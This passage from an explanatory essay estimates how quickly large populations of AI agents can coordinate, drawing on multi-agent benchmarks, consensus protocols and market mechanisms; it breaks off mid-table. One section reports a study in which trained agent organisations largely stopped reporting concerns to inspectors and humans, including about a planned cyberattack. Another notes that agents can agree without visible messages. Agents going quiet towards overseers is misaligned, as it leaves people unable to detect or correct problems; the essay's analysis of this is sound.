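The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the orchestrator's gain on Finance Agent is a rise from 35% to 63%. Finance Agent tasks divide easily. One agent can study a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short series of steps, each dependent on the one before. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team under an orchestrator assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although neither task needed its own agent, and only the third agent did necessary work.

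Averaged over all the benchmarks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They also used more turns, meaning exchanges in which an agent reasons and responds. A single agent took 7 turns on average, a team of peers 26, a team with an orchestrator 28 and a hybrid team 44. The team figures add up all the agents' turns, some of which happened in parallel, so they don't show how much longer a team took to finish.

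Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns, which rises faster than the number of agents and reaches about 157 for a team of ten. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. An operator that buys more capacity for each instance it adds, as in the running example, does not face this limit. The tasks were also very small, so overhead took up a larger share of the work, as it did in the Princeton experiments. The average budget was 4,800 tokens, which an instance writes in about a minute and a half, compared with 18 million in the running example.

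The finding that held up best is that adding agents was unlikely to help when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. On the two software benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether teams would improve the result in 15 of 16 cases (94%). However, each score on these benchmarks came from only 20 tasks, so luck may account for some of that accuracy. A single agent could fall below the threshold through bad luck, and a team with average luck would then probably beat it.

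The revision weakened several of the original claims. The first version tested 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and the revision added more configurations and two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The original formula for predicting a configuration's score accounted for 51% of the variation in held-out tests. In the larger study the figure is 37%, or 41% with another measure of the models' ability. The original also found that coordination was especially harmful on tasks with many tools, but this effect is no longer statistically reliable once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks. Kim and colleagues now call the 45% threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle.

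One widely quoted result also needs correcting. Kim and Liu wrote that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. According to the revised preprint, these numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the agents' records. Independent teams failed tasks only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% versus 53%).

The formula picked the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, but it did badly on newer models. It predicted that the hybrid would do best on BrowseComp-Plus for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, and it was wrong for all three.

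Kim and colleagues ran a smaller, indirect test of Garicano's idea of putting the most knowledgeable people at the top. They built teams from a strong and a weak model of the same family. In all three families tested, teams did slightly better on BrowseComp-Plus when the weak model was the orchestrator and the strong one did the work. Claude teams, for example, scored 42% this way and 37% with the roles reversed. This suggests that a strong manager cannot make up for weak workers, but the test is indirect because the orchestrators handed out all the work instead of waiting for hard questions.

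None of the teams in the study had more than one level of management, and the study compares accuracy, not clock time. It is useful for deciding whether a task suits a group at all, because a faster reporting tree won't help with a task that doesn't.

### Hierarchies that emerged in training

Kim and colleagues chose the structures in advance. When the Princeton teams organised themselves, they typically took longer than a single agent did. But training can change how agents organise. General Reasoning, the company behind Avalon-M1, has tested this with a 120-billion-parameter model.

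In Zarov and colleagues' set-up, an agent called the CEO receives a task and can hire up to eight specialists. All of them are copies of the same model. They share files and a message board, can write to one another directly, and can read any teammate's full record. During training, every agent got the same reward, based on what the group achieved within a time limit. Discussion therefore increased that reward only if it helped the group get more done in time.

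They compare two simple models of what coordination costs. If each contact takes a share *c* of an agent's time, then in an organisation of *n* agents the average agent spends

*everyone in contact with everyone: c × (n − 1)*

*reporting tree: 2c × (n − 1) ÷ n*

In a fully connected organisation of *n* agents, each agent has *n* − 1 contacts. If the same agents are arranged in a tree, there are only *n* − 1 links in total. Each link connects two agents and takes up time for both, so the average agent has just under two contacts, however large the tree becomes.

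With one specialist, the organisation spent 12% of its working time on coordination. Both formulas give *c* for two agents, so *c* is 12%. For nine agents, the tree formula then gives 21% and the fully connected formula 96%. The measured share was 30%, much closer to the tree. Zarov and colleagues estimated *c* from all the group sizes together and also found that, of the two formulas, only the tree fitted well. With ten agents and the same *c*, a fully connected organisation would have no time left for its task.

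For a thousand agents, the tree formula gives an average overhead of 24%. This average is the same for good and bad trees, because every tree of that size has 999 links. If one orchestrator had all 999 other agents as direct subordinates, the average would still be 24%, but the orchestrator would need about 120 times as much time as it has. Zarov and colleagues note that their model puts no limit on delay and that a hub can still have too much to do.

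Early in training, nearly all specialists reported straight to the CEO. In software-building tasks, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires at that stage to 11% by the end of training, after 200 steps. The other specialists in these teams read the lead's record 15 times as often as one another's, and the CEO looked at it 25 times as often as any other specialist's.

This fits Bolton and Dewatripont's hub better than Radner's hierarchy. The leads did twice as much of the building as other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest, so they were not mainly readers and summarisers. Everyone else could see the state of the project by looking at what the lead had built. Zarov and colleagues compare this to the surgical team described in Brooks's book, in which one person does the central work and the others support them.

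It is unclear how far this supports the theory. The model had learned from human writing, which often describes teams with lead engineers, so it may have imitated a familiar arrangement that happened to work. An organisation of nine also has room for only one layer of middle managers, and the scores could have risen for reasons other than leads becoming more common. Still, nobody told the agents to form a hierarchy, and the records show that they used it.

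### About a third of the time

Organisations with eight hires scored higher than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The largest gains came on divisible work, such as a set of professional tasks where the score rose from 21% to 37%. The organisations did worse than the single agent on two of the three software benchmarks.

These results don't follow the 45% rule. The organisation outscored the single agent on six of the eight benchmarks where the single agent scored above 45%, and on six of the eight where the single agent scored below. The gains above the threshold were mostly smaller, as Kim and colleagues would expect, but the organisation could use far more tokens than the single agent, and the model had learned to work in groups.

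To separate these effects, Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. The single agent achieved about four-fifths of the organisation's gain but took about three times as long. On difficult proof problems, it needed 132 minutes per problem, while the organisation needed 48. Eight independent agents, followed by a step to select the best answer, took about 1.8 times as long as the organisation, partly because the selection had to wait for the slowest agent.

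The formula for working backwards from a trial gives a serial share of about 25%, including overhead, for a speed-up of 3 with nine agents. That is in the same range as the share for Moonshot's swarm and five times the share in the running example.

The single agent in this comparison had to write several times as much as it normally would. The organisation took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long as an ordinary single agent, which stopped when it thought it was done, on 11 of 12 benchmarks, and three times as long on the shortest one. Replacing one agent with an organisation may therefore improve the answer but delay the decision.

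Zarov and colleagues calculated all these times rather than measuring them. They call the result derived latency and follow a method from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. They give each agent its own clock and replay the record of what it did. The clock advances by one second for every 15,000 new tokens the agent reads, one second for every 50 tokens it writes, and the actual time its tools took. An agent that reads 30,000 new tokens, writes 6,000 and waits 30 seconds for a tool moves forward by 2 + 120 + 30 = 152 seconds. A specialist's clock starts at the time the CEO hired it. The time for the whole run is the latest time on any clock at the end.

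This makes the comparison fairer, because a busy server cannot make one method look slow. But it assumes that nine agents run as fast as one. In practice, agents may have to share chips or wait in a queue, which is much more likely with a thousand agents than with nine. The time limit in training also used derived latency, so the organisations were trained on the same measure of time that was later used to evaluate them.

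The method also fixes the writing speed at 50 tokens per second. If the lone agent spent nearly all of its 132 minutes writing, hardware three times as fast would cut its time to 44 minutes, slightly less than the organisation took. OpenAI's fast service offers up to 14 times normal speed. An organisation could use fast hardware too, but an overseer shouldn't assume that an organisation is always faster than a lone agent.

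### When an organisation overtakes one agent

Organisations lose some time at the start, while the CEO plans and hires. Zarov and colleagues measured how long it takes to make up this time on EdgeBench, a set of open-ended research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours. The score at any moment is the best result so far.

The single agent led at first. Organisations with two or four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours (24 minutes) of derived latency and stayed ahead, but only by a small margin. After 12 hours they scored 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent. The organisation with eight specialists never gained a lasting lead and ended at 18.1%. Zarov and colleagues advise caution about the crossing point, since a small change in either curve would move it a lot.

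How much the delay matters also depends on the task. In a test on research questions, the organisation and the single agent each got a fixed time to gather information and unlimited time to write the answer. The organisation did worse with 3 minutes to gather information, but better with 5, 10 or 20. The start-up time could determine which is faster for a decision that takes minutes, but 24 minutes would hardly matter on a 100-hour task.

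### Trust inside the organisation, and reports outside it

In some ways, training made the agents trust each other, as one might expect since they all shared one reward. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10% of team runs at the start of training and in nearly 60% towards the end.

But in a separate game, eight copies each chose between a safe payoff and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that cooperated fell from 98% to 56% during training. Later versions reasoned more about the risk that the other copies would not cooperate. So anyone making an estimate should not assume that identical agents will agree quickly.

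Training also changed how often agents reported concerns to people outside the organisation. In one test scenario, the agents could have taken control away from a human committee, but none did. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards this happened in at most 7% of runs. In a scenario where other agents were planning a cyberattack, the share of runs with a report to the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero, although the agents still refused to take part. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then mostly recovered.

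Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, though their experiments don't establish the cause. The change could matter more to overseers than an hour of delay in a reporting tree. Overseers who rely on members of the group to warn them may see the first sign of a problem much later, or not at all, while the group's own managers remain well informed.

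## Working out what agreement costs

A reporting tree can bring a thousand instances' findings to one orchestrator in an hour, but the population hasn't decided anything until a required number of its members, called the quorum, accept the result. The same agents can take seconds or most of a day to decide, depending on the quorum.

### How many members have to be ready

Suppose 1,000 agents consider a proposal separately, and each takes an hour on average to make up its mind. Assume the times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an agent still at work is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already spent. With 1,000 agents at work, the first finishes after 1/1,000 of an hour on average. That leaves 999, so the next finishes 1/999 of an hour later, and so on. The average time until *k* of *N* agents are ready is therefore

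*time = mean × (1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − k + 1))*

| Who has to be ready | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 6 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| A majority | 51 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Two-thirds | 66 minutes | 66 minutes |
| All but one | 1.9 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Everyone | 2.9 hours | 7.5 hours |

A larger group is slower if everyone has to agree and much faster if any one agent can act alone. If a majority or two-thirds is enough, group size hardly affects speed. Waiting for the last of the thousand agents takes one of the 7.5 hours, so proceeding without the slowest few saves a lot of time.

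The exponential distribution exaggerates the extremes, because under it, some agents finish an hour's thinking in seconds. If every agent needed at least half an hour, plus a random extra time averaging another half hour, the first would be ready after 30 minutes, a majority after 51 minutes and all of them after 4.2 hours.

### When one member is enough

Some actions need no quorum because any member can carry them out alone, as when one agent with the right password publishes a file or deletes a backup. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that groups take such actions too often, even if every member means well. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 one landowner who thought it was a good idea did so.

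If each of *N* agents has an independent chance *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

In one of their examples, each agent has a 16% chance of making the mistake, so with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. With a thousand agents, a 0.1% chance each raises it to 63%. To keep that group's risk below 1%, each agent's chance of making the mistake would have to be less than about 1 in 100,000.

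Unanimity has the opposite problem, since one mistaken veto can stop a good proposal. If each of a thousand agents has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting, they will all approve a good proposal about once in 23,000 attempts. A majority vote largely avoids both problems, as long as the members' mistakes are independent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which members who could act alone hold back enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by talking, which takes time, or each agent can correct for the bias without sending a message, by asking whether the action would still look good if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In their example, where a typical error in estimating the action's value is 1, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 with two agents and above 1 with four.

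*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accordingly argues that the curse doesn't apply to agents in general. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that the historical record doesn't clearly support Bostrom and colleagues' principle, as they themselves concede.

The silent correction takes almost no time, but to use it, an agent has to know roughly how many others could act, and an instance may have no idea how many copies are running. Overseers should also check what each agent can do, not only how the group is supposed to decide, because if every instance has the password, any one of them can act alone even when the instructions require a vote.

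### Recording a decision through a leader

When a group does need a quorum, it can use a consensus protocol, a fixed procedure by which separate computers agree on one value although some may fail. Companies rely on these protocols to keep several copies of a database identical. The classic one is Paxos. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, presented Raft, which gives an equivalent result and is easier to follow:

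1. One server is the leader and regularly signals to the others that it is still running.
2. If a server hears nothing for a random time, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, it becomes a candidate and asks the others for votes. Each server has one vote per election, and a candidate with a majority becomes the leader.
3. The leader writes each new proposal in its own log and sends it to all the others.
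4. The others write it in their logs and confirm. Once a majority has recorded the proposal, counting the leader, the decision is final and the leader tells the rest.

Any two majorities share at least one member, and servers don't vote for a candidate whose log is behind their own. A server can therefore become leader only if its log contains every final decision.

The random wait makes it unlikely that two candidates start at once and split the vote. According to *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2016), a set of lecture slides, this works well if the wait is much longer than a message takes to reach everyone. With a thousand servers, the average gap between one server's timeout and the next would be only 0.15 milliseconds, so several candidates would probably start before the first request for votes arrived. Operators normally run the protocol on a handful of servers, often five, and let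 everyone else read the result, and a population of a thousand agents could do the same.

### Protecting the record against liars

Raft assumes that a broken server stops answering. A Byzantine fault is worse, because the faulty member can do anything, including telling different members different things. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, describe a protocol that tolerates such faults:

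1. The leader gives the proposal a number and sends it to every member.
2. Each of the other members tells everyone what it received, so the leader cannot get different proposals accepted.
3. A member that has seen enough matching messages announces that it is ready, and carries out the decision once enough members have announced the same thing.

The group size *n* needed for agreement depends on *f*, the number of faulty members the group has to tolerate. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerence*, a set of course notes from the University of Maryland, derives the minimum *n*. The *f* faulty members may never answer, so the group has to be able to decide with *n* − *f* answers. But the silent members may be honest and merely slow, in which case *f* of the answers could come from faulty members. The honest answers have to outnumber the faulty ones, so (*n* − *f*) − *f* must be greater than *f*,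 which means *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

A group of 1,000 can therefore tolerate 333 faulty members, with a quorum of 2*f* + 1 = 667. Any two quorums share at least 334 members, and at least one of those is honest, so two conflicting decisions can't both pass.

| For 1,000 members | Raft | Castro and Liskov's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Failures tolerated | 499 that stop answering | 333 of any kind |
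| Quorum | 501 | 667 |
| Message steps, with a working leader | 2 | 3 |
| Messages per decision | about 2,000 | about 2 million |
| Signal delay within a data centre | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.75 milliseconds |
| Signal delay over 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds |
| Signal delay over 10,000 km | 100 milliseconds | 150 milliseconds |

These delays are based on an assumed round trip of half a millisecond within a data centre, and on signals travelling between data centres at the speed of light in fibre. They exclude the time members need to process messages. In Castro and Liskov's protocol each member receives about 2,000 messages per decision, so checking them at 50 microseconds each would add a tenth of a second. Even so, both protocols finish long before an agent could write a paragraph.

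Agreement takes more rounds in the worst case. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a proof that exact agreement in a group that may include *f* faulty members needs at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages. For 333 faulty members, the minimum is 334 rounds, which would take less than a tenth of a second at a quarter of a millisecond each, but almost 17 hours if each round were a three-minute exchange between language models.

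### Why no protocol can promise to finish

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that in an asynchronous system, where a message can take any length of time to arrive, every consensus protocol might run forever even if only one member is faulty. The result settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years, according to *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008). Researchers already knew how to reach consensus in synchronous systems, where messages arrive within a known time.

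Agreement is difficult because nobody can tell a crashed member from a slow one. If the others wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead, its message may arrive later and contradict them. Fischer and colleagues showed that with unlucky enough delays, a group that never risks contradicting itself can remain undecided indefinitely.

The proof rules out a guarantee that the group will finish, but a group can still finish nearly every time and ensure that it never reaches two conflicting decisions. Real systems give up the guarantee of finishing and use timeouts. When Raft's servers stop hearing from their leader, they assume it has failed and hold a new election. They choose their waiting times at random so that unlucky timing is unlikely to keep recurring.

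A timeout of 300 milliseconds would be too short for agents, though, because an agent working on a hard question may be silent for minutes. The timeout must be long enough for agents to think, so a single crashed agent can cause a delay of minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for a crashed server.

### Work that needs no agreement

Avoiding coordination altogether is often faster. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) reports that some of the best systems for storing data on many processors can spend 90% of their time waiting for coordination. A design without coordination ran more than a hundred times as fast.

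The CALM theorem, which researchers have formally proved, states that a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program is monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them.

Their main example compares two similar tasks, deadlock detection and garbage collection. In a deadlock, several programs each wait for another in the group, so none can continue. If machines share their records of which programs are waiting for which, any machine that finds a closed loop can report a deadlock at once, because no later information will remove the loop. Garbage collection means deleting data that no program can reach any more. A machine with no record of a path to a piece of data must check with all the others before deleting it, because one of them may have such a record.

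If a thousand agents search documents for evidence that a supplier is insolvent, the first to find clear evidence can settle the question by reporting it immediately. But an agent can't conclude that no such evidence exists until it knows that all thousand have finished. Choosing the best of several options also requires waiting for every report, since the last one could change the ranking.

People can sometimes redesign a task to need less coordination. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe Amazon's online shopping cart, which several servers track at once. Adding an item is monotonic but deleting one is not, so the servers keep a second list of deleted items that also only grows. Checking out still requires coordination, because an update may arrive late. In a later design, the customer's browser sends a list of all its updates with the order, and each server waits until it has them all. An orchestrator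 could do the same with a list of the reports it expects, and would not have to ask the instances whether they have finished.

*Complete CALM* (2026) notes that earlier results show that non-monotonic programs need coordination somewhere, but not what that coordination has to accomplish or where it belongs. The paper tries to work out both. In the running example, the 1,000 instances can work in parallel and send in their findings without agreeing on anything, and they need to agree only on the final choice.

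### From a recorded value to a judgement

A consensus protocol ensures that every member records the same choice, but not that the choice is a good one. According to the Maryland notes, Castro and Liskov's protocol assumes that all members start in the same state and that the same operation always has the same result. Honest members therefore give identical answers, and any difference points to a fault. Honest AI agents, however, can give different answers because they have read different things, or because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

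Agreeing on a judgement takes discussion, and the discussion can fail. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a small Qwen model an easy task. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. Only 41.6% of the groups succeeded, and most of the others ran out of rounds. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

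The larger of the two models did much better, at 67.4% compared with 15.8%. It also did better, and took half as long, when its instructions didn't mention that some agents might be malicious. None were malicious in these tests, so the warning alone delayed agreement.

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of a small Llama model and a varying number of malicious ones. With six malicious agents, a suitable protocol can guarantee agreement in a group this size, but the agents did not reach agreement in any trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Anand and Pappas then had each honest agent ignore the highest and lowest few numbers it received, a standard technique that predates language models. This brought agreement close to 100%. However, the malicious agents were easy to filter out because they always pushed towards the extremes, and cleverer ones might have stayed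 in the middle.

Agents can't sort written arguments from lowest to highest as they can numbers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the technique by having each agent judge how much to trust the messages it receives before it revises its own answer. This works for questions whose answers somebody can check, but many real decisions don't have such answers.

Newer models seem much better at reaching agreement. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 copies of a model in a network and had them choose between red and blue. Half were told to prefer red and half to prefer blue. If all 36 chose the same colour within 50 rounds, each copy earned 20 pence if it was their preferred colour and 15 pence if it wasn't. Otherwise they earned nothing.

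Six older open models agreed in only 7.6% of games, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 71%. People in comparable experiments agreed between 18% and 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely than the open models to stick with its own choice and more likely to follow the majority of its neighbours. Most groups that agreed did so in fewer than 30 rounds, and groups that hadn't agreed by then were usually stuck.

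The shape of the network also mattered. In one version, the agents formed nine cliques of four, with a single link from each clique to the next. When agents could see their neighbours' colours but not send messages, GPT-5.6 Sol never reached agreement in this network, though it did in 86% of its other games. So although dividing an organisation into close-knit teams saves a lot of time on messages, it may take longer to settle a disagreement between teams.

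### When discussion makes the answer worse

A team can also spend time on discussion and end up with a worse answer than one member already had. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss problems for four rounds and then vote. In one task, the teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be to survivors of a yacht fire, and one agent on each team had the official answers from the US Coast Guard. The teams' rankings had 56% more error than that agent's own. Telling the teams which agent was the expert didn't help.

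The transcripts suggest this happened because the other agents tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams that compromised more did worse. The losses grew as teams went from two agents to eight. But compromising also protected teams against a member trying to sabotage the result.

These survival tasks used small, older models. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on five academic benchmarks, and report that teams fell 6.3 to 41.1% short of their experts. They counted as the "expert" whichever agent had the right answer to each question, which nobody could know in advance. The teams trailed the best single model by half a point to two points on four benchmarks and by about ten points on the fifth. They also beat a vote without discussion on all five, by 2 to 14 points. So discussion can be worth the time unless somebody already knows which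 agent to trust, in which case asking that agent is quicker and at least as good.

### The Flag Game

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied what happens when agents see different evidence. They hid a national flag and showed each agent a random piece covering a sixteenth of it. The agents then took turns sending one another a guess and a one-sentence reason. The groups ranged from 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

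| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into rival camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The ranges come from different cut-offs for what counts as agreement or a camp. The remaining groups had no clear camps. On average, agents' final guesses were most accurate in groups of 16.

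Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the pattern to the evidence a group's agents happen to have. Some pieces clearly show the right country, some seem to show a rival, and many are ambiguous. A red and white piece of the French flag, for example, also fits Peru's flag. Agents with clear evidence mostly keep their opinion, and the rest copy what they hear.

Suppose 20% of pieces point clearly to the right country and 5% to one rival. A group of four has a 41% chance of containing no clear evidence for the right country, so it may well agree on a wrong one. In a group of 16, that chance is only 3%, but the chance that someone has clear evidence for the rival is 56%. In a group of 64, the chance that someone has evidence for the rival is 96%, so nearly every group of that size contains convinced members on both sides.

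Such a split can last indefinitely, because neither side converts the other's convinced members and both keep influencing everyone else. A population that requires unanimity would then never decide, so it needs a rule for ending the discussion, such as a majority vote after a fixed time or a manager with the final say.

The peak at 16 is weak evidence for any particular group size. Pavlova and Tanaka ran about 40 games per size, so the difference in correct agreement between 16 agents and 128 is only about five games. Shaw also says in NTT Research's own summary, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, that the number 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating. The disappearance of wrong agreement in large groups is harder to attribute to chance.

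Instructions also made a large difference. When eight agents could all see one another's guesses, telling them to treat those guesses as strong rather than weak evidence raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. In the one-to-one version, the strongest such instruction did worse than a moderate one because agents relied too much on whoever had spoken to them.

### Whether identical copies need to talk

If all thousand instances are copies of one model, they may have little to discuss, because copies given the same information and question usually reach the same conclusion. They may also coordinate when there is no right answer. The economist Thomas Schelling found that people who had to meet in New York without arranging a place often chose Grand Central Station, an obvious choice that he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether language models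 coordinate in a similar way.

Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational agents cannot disagree if they start with the same beliefs and know one another's current conclusions. Critics doubt that it applies to people, partly because people never start with the same beliefs. Copies of a model come much closer to doing so, but for the theorem to apply, somebody still has to communicate each copy's conclusions to the others.

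The experiments show how much of this advantage copies lose once they have different information or aims. In each group, the agents that disagreed about flags, numbers and colours were all copies of one model. A thousand instances that have each spent several minutes on a different part of a task will also have different contexts. An operator can remove some of the disagreement by giving every instance the same summary before asking for a decision, which is much quicker than a debate.

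Copies that agree may share the same mistake. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, about 100 will be wrong, and the majority will almost certainly be right. If they always make the same errors, there is a 10% chance that all thousand are wrong, and they will agree immediately. Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse, since a thousand agents that always make the same mistakes are no more likely to misjudge an action than one agent.

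Ordinary software has the same problem. A Byzantine protocol tolerates faults in up to a third of its members, but a bug in a program they all run affects all of them. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post on Castro and Liskov's work, mentions the remedy of having separate teams write different versions. This doesn't always help, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes. The equivalent for agents is mixing AI models. In the Flag Game, mixed groups of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than groups of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate by themselves but made different errors.

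Agents that agree without discussion give overseers less warning. In several of the networks Jones and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached agreement without sending any messages, only by watching what their neighbours chose, so an overseer watching the message log for a debate would have seen nothing.

### Fifteen minutes for the running example

The running example allows for five rounds of discussion. In each round, the orchestrator writes an 1,800-token proposal in 36 seconds, and all thousand instances consider it at the same time. They take 2 minutes on average to reply with a vote and any short objection. If reply times are exponentially distributed, two-thirds of the votes arrive after about 2.2 minutes. A program counts the votes and picks the most common objection for the next proposal. A round therefore takes about 3 minutes, and five rounds take about 15.

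This raises the population's decision time with a reporting tree from 6.1 hours to about 6.3, or to 6.5 if each instance also writes to twenty colleagues. Recording the final decision with a consensus protocol adds less than a second.

The quorum affects the time more than the number of agents does. If the orchestrator waited for every vote, a round would take almost 16 minutes and the whole discussion about 80. The number of rounds is the least certain part of the estimate. Copies with the same summary might need only one round, while a group that needed 30, as some of Jones and colleagues' groups nearly did, would take an hour and a half even with the quorum. A group that split into camps could go on for any number of rounds, so the operator should set a limit in advance and decide what happens when the group reaches it.

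## Using prices in place of discussion

Discussion takes about 15 minutes in the running example, and in some experiments groups of agents talked until they ran out of rounds. Markets coordinate millions of people who never talk to one another. A population of agents that used prices might avoid some of the delay, at least for decisions that can be based on prices.

### Hayek's example of tin

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) explains how a market manages this. Hayek, an economist, argued against the idea that a central planner could run an economy. The planner would need to know facts like which ship is sailing half-empty and which machine is standing idle. These facts are scattered among many people, change daily, and are lost when somebody adds them up into statistics. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot, but that person doesn't know what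 is happening elsewhere.

Prices can coordinate people who don't know why conditions have changed. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes more expensive. The people who use it don't need to know which happened, only that they should use less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the people who use those economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although nobody has given an order and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

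A population of agents that shares a few fast chips could work the same way. When the chips run short, the operator raises the price per minute, and instances with less urgent work wait or use slower chips. The operator sends one number to all thousand instances, so no orchestrator has to read a thousand written requests.

Hayek's argument is about how little each participant needs to know, and he doesn't estimate how quickly a market responds. He also grants that market adjustments are probably never perfect and that prices work less well when they are rigid. Copies of one model can pool information far more easily than people can, which weakens his case against central planning.

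Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the facts would need something like prices, because it could not reconsider every use of every resource after each small change. It would give each scarce resource a number for its importance to the whole plan, and look only at those numbers after each change. A single system can therefore save time this way too.

### How many numbers a market has to send

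In the 1970s, Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, turned Hayek's intuition into mathematics. They worked out how much people have to communicate to confirm that an allocation is efficient, which means that nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. Segal (2006) summarises the result: of all the continuous ways to confirm this, market prices use the fewest numbers. ("Continuous" rules out tricks such as packing many numbers into the digits of one.)

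With *N* agents and *L* goods, the market needs

*numbers = N × (L − 1)*

When agents trade *L* goods and one good serves as money, *L* − 1 of the numbers they exchange are prices, and the rest describe who trades what. A thousand agents trading ten goods need 9,000 numbers, or nine per agent. At three tokens per number, an agent could write its share in about half a second.

The result assumes that somebody has already found the right prices and the agents only have to check them, so it doesn't show how long finding them takes. It also assumes convex preferences, which roughly means that people like a mixture of goods at least as much as the extremes. This assumption often fails when goods come in whole units and are worth more together than apart.

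Suppose two agents want time on a test machine that is free for two hours. Agent 1 needs both hours for a long test that would save the group 10 hours of work. Agent 2 needs only one hour, either one, and would save the group 6 hours of work. The group saves the most if agent 1 gets both hours. But agent 2 will want an hour unless each one costs at least 6, and then both together cost at least 12, which is more than they are worth to agent 1. No price per hour leads to the best result, so the operator would need a separate price for the pair, for example 9 for both hours and 7 for one.

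*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any way of communicating that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. In the worst case this means a price for every possible bundle, and *L* items form 2^*L* − 1 bundles. The last column shows how long an instance would take to write all the prices at 50 tokens per second, even if each price were a single token.

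| Items | Bundles | Writing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 20 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 6 hours |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 8 months |

The proof holds even if every agent reports its preferences truthfully, so copies that all want the same thing still face the problem. Accepting a less than optimal allocation doesn't help much either. The simplest method is to auction all the items as one bundle, and Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing a larger share of the possible value than the bundle auction does requires exponentially many bits.

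Allocation is much easier when the items are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes an agent want less of another. One price per item is then enough. If all the items are identical, agents can get as close as they like to the best allocation with very little communication. Before relying on prices, an operator should therefore check whether the pieces of work are worth much more in particular combinations.

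### An auction for three tasks

Dimitri Bertsekas, an electrical engineer, proposed an auction algorithm in 1979 in which agents bid for tasks. Suppose three agents have read different documents and each has to take one of three tasks. An agent will finish a task sooner if it has read the relevant material. The table shows how many minutes each agent would save on each task compared with an agent that has read none of the documents.

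| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 12 | 8 |

All prices start at zero. In each round, every agent without a task works out its margin on each one, which is the minutes saved minus the current price. It bids for the task with the largest margin:

*bid = current price + (largest margin − second-largest margin) + 1*

The 1 at the end is a minimum step that keeps the prices moving. The highest bidder holds the task, and its bid becomes the new price.

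| Round | Bids | Result |
|---|---|---|
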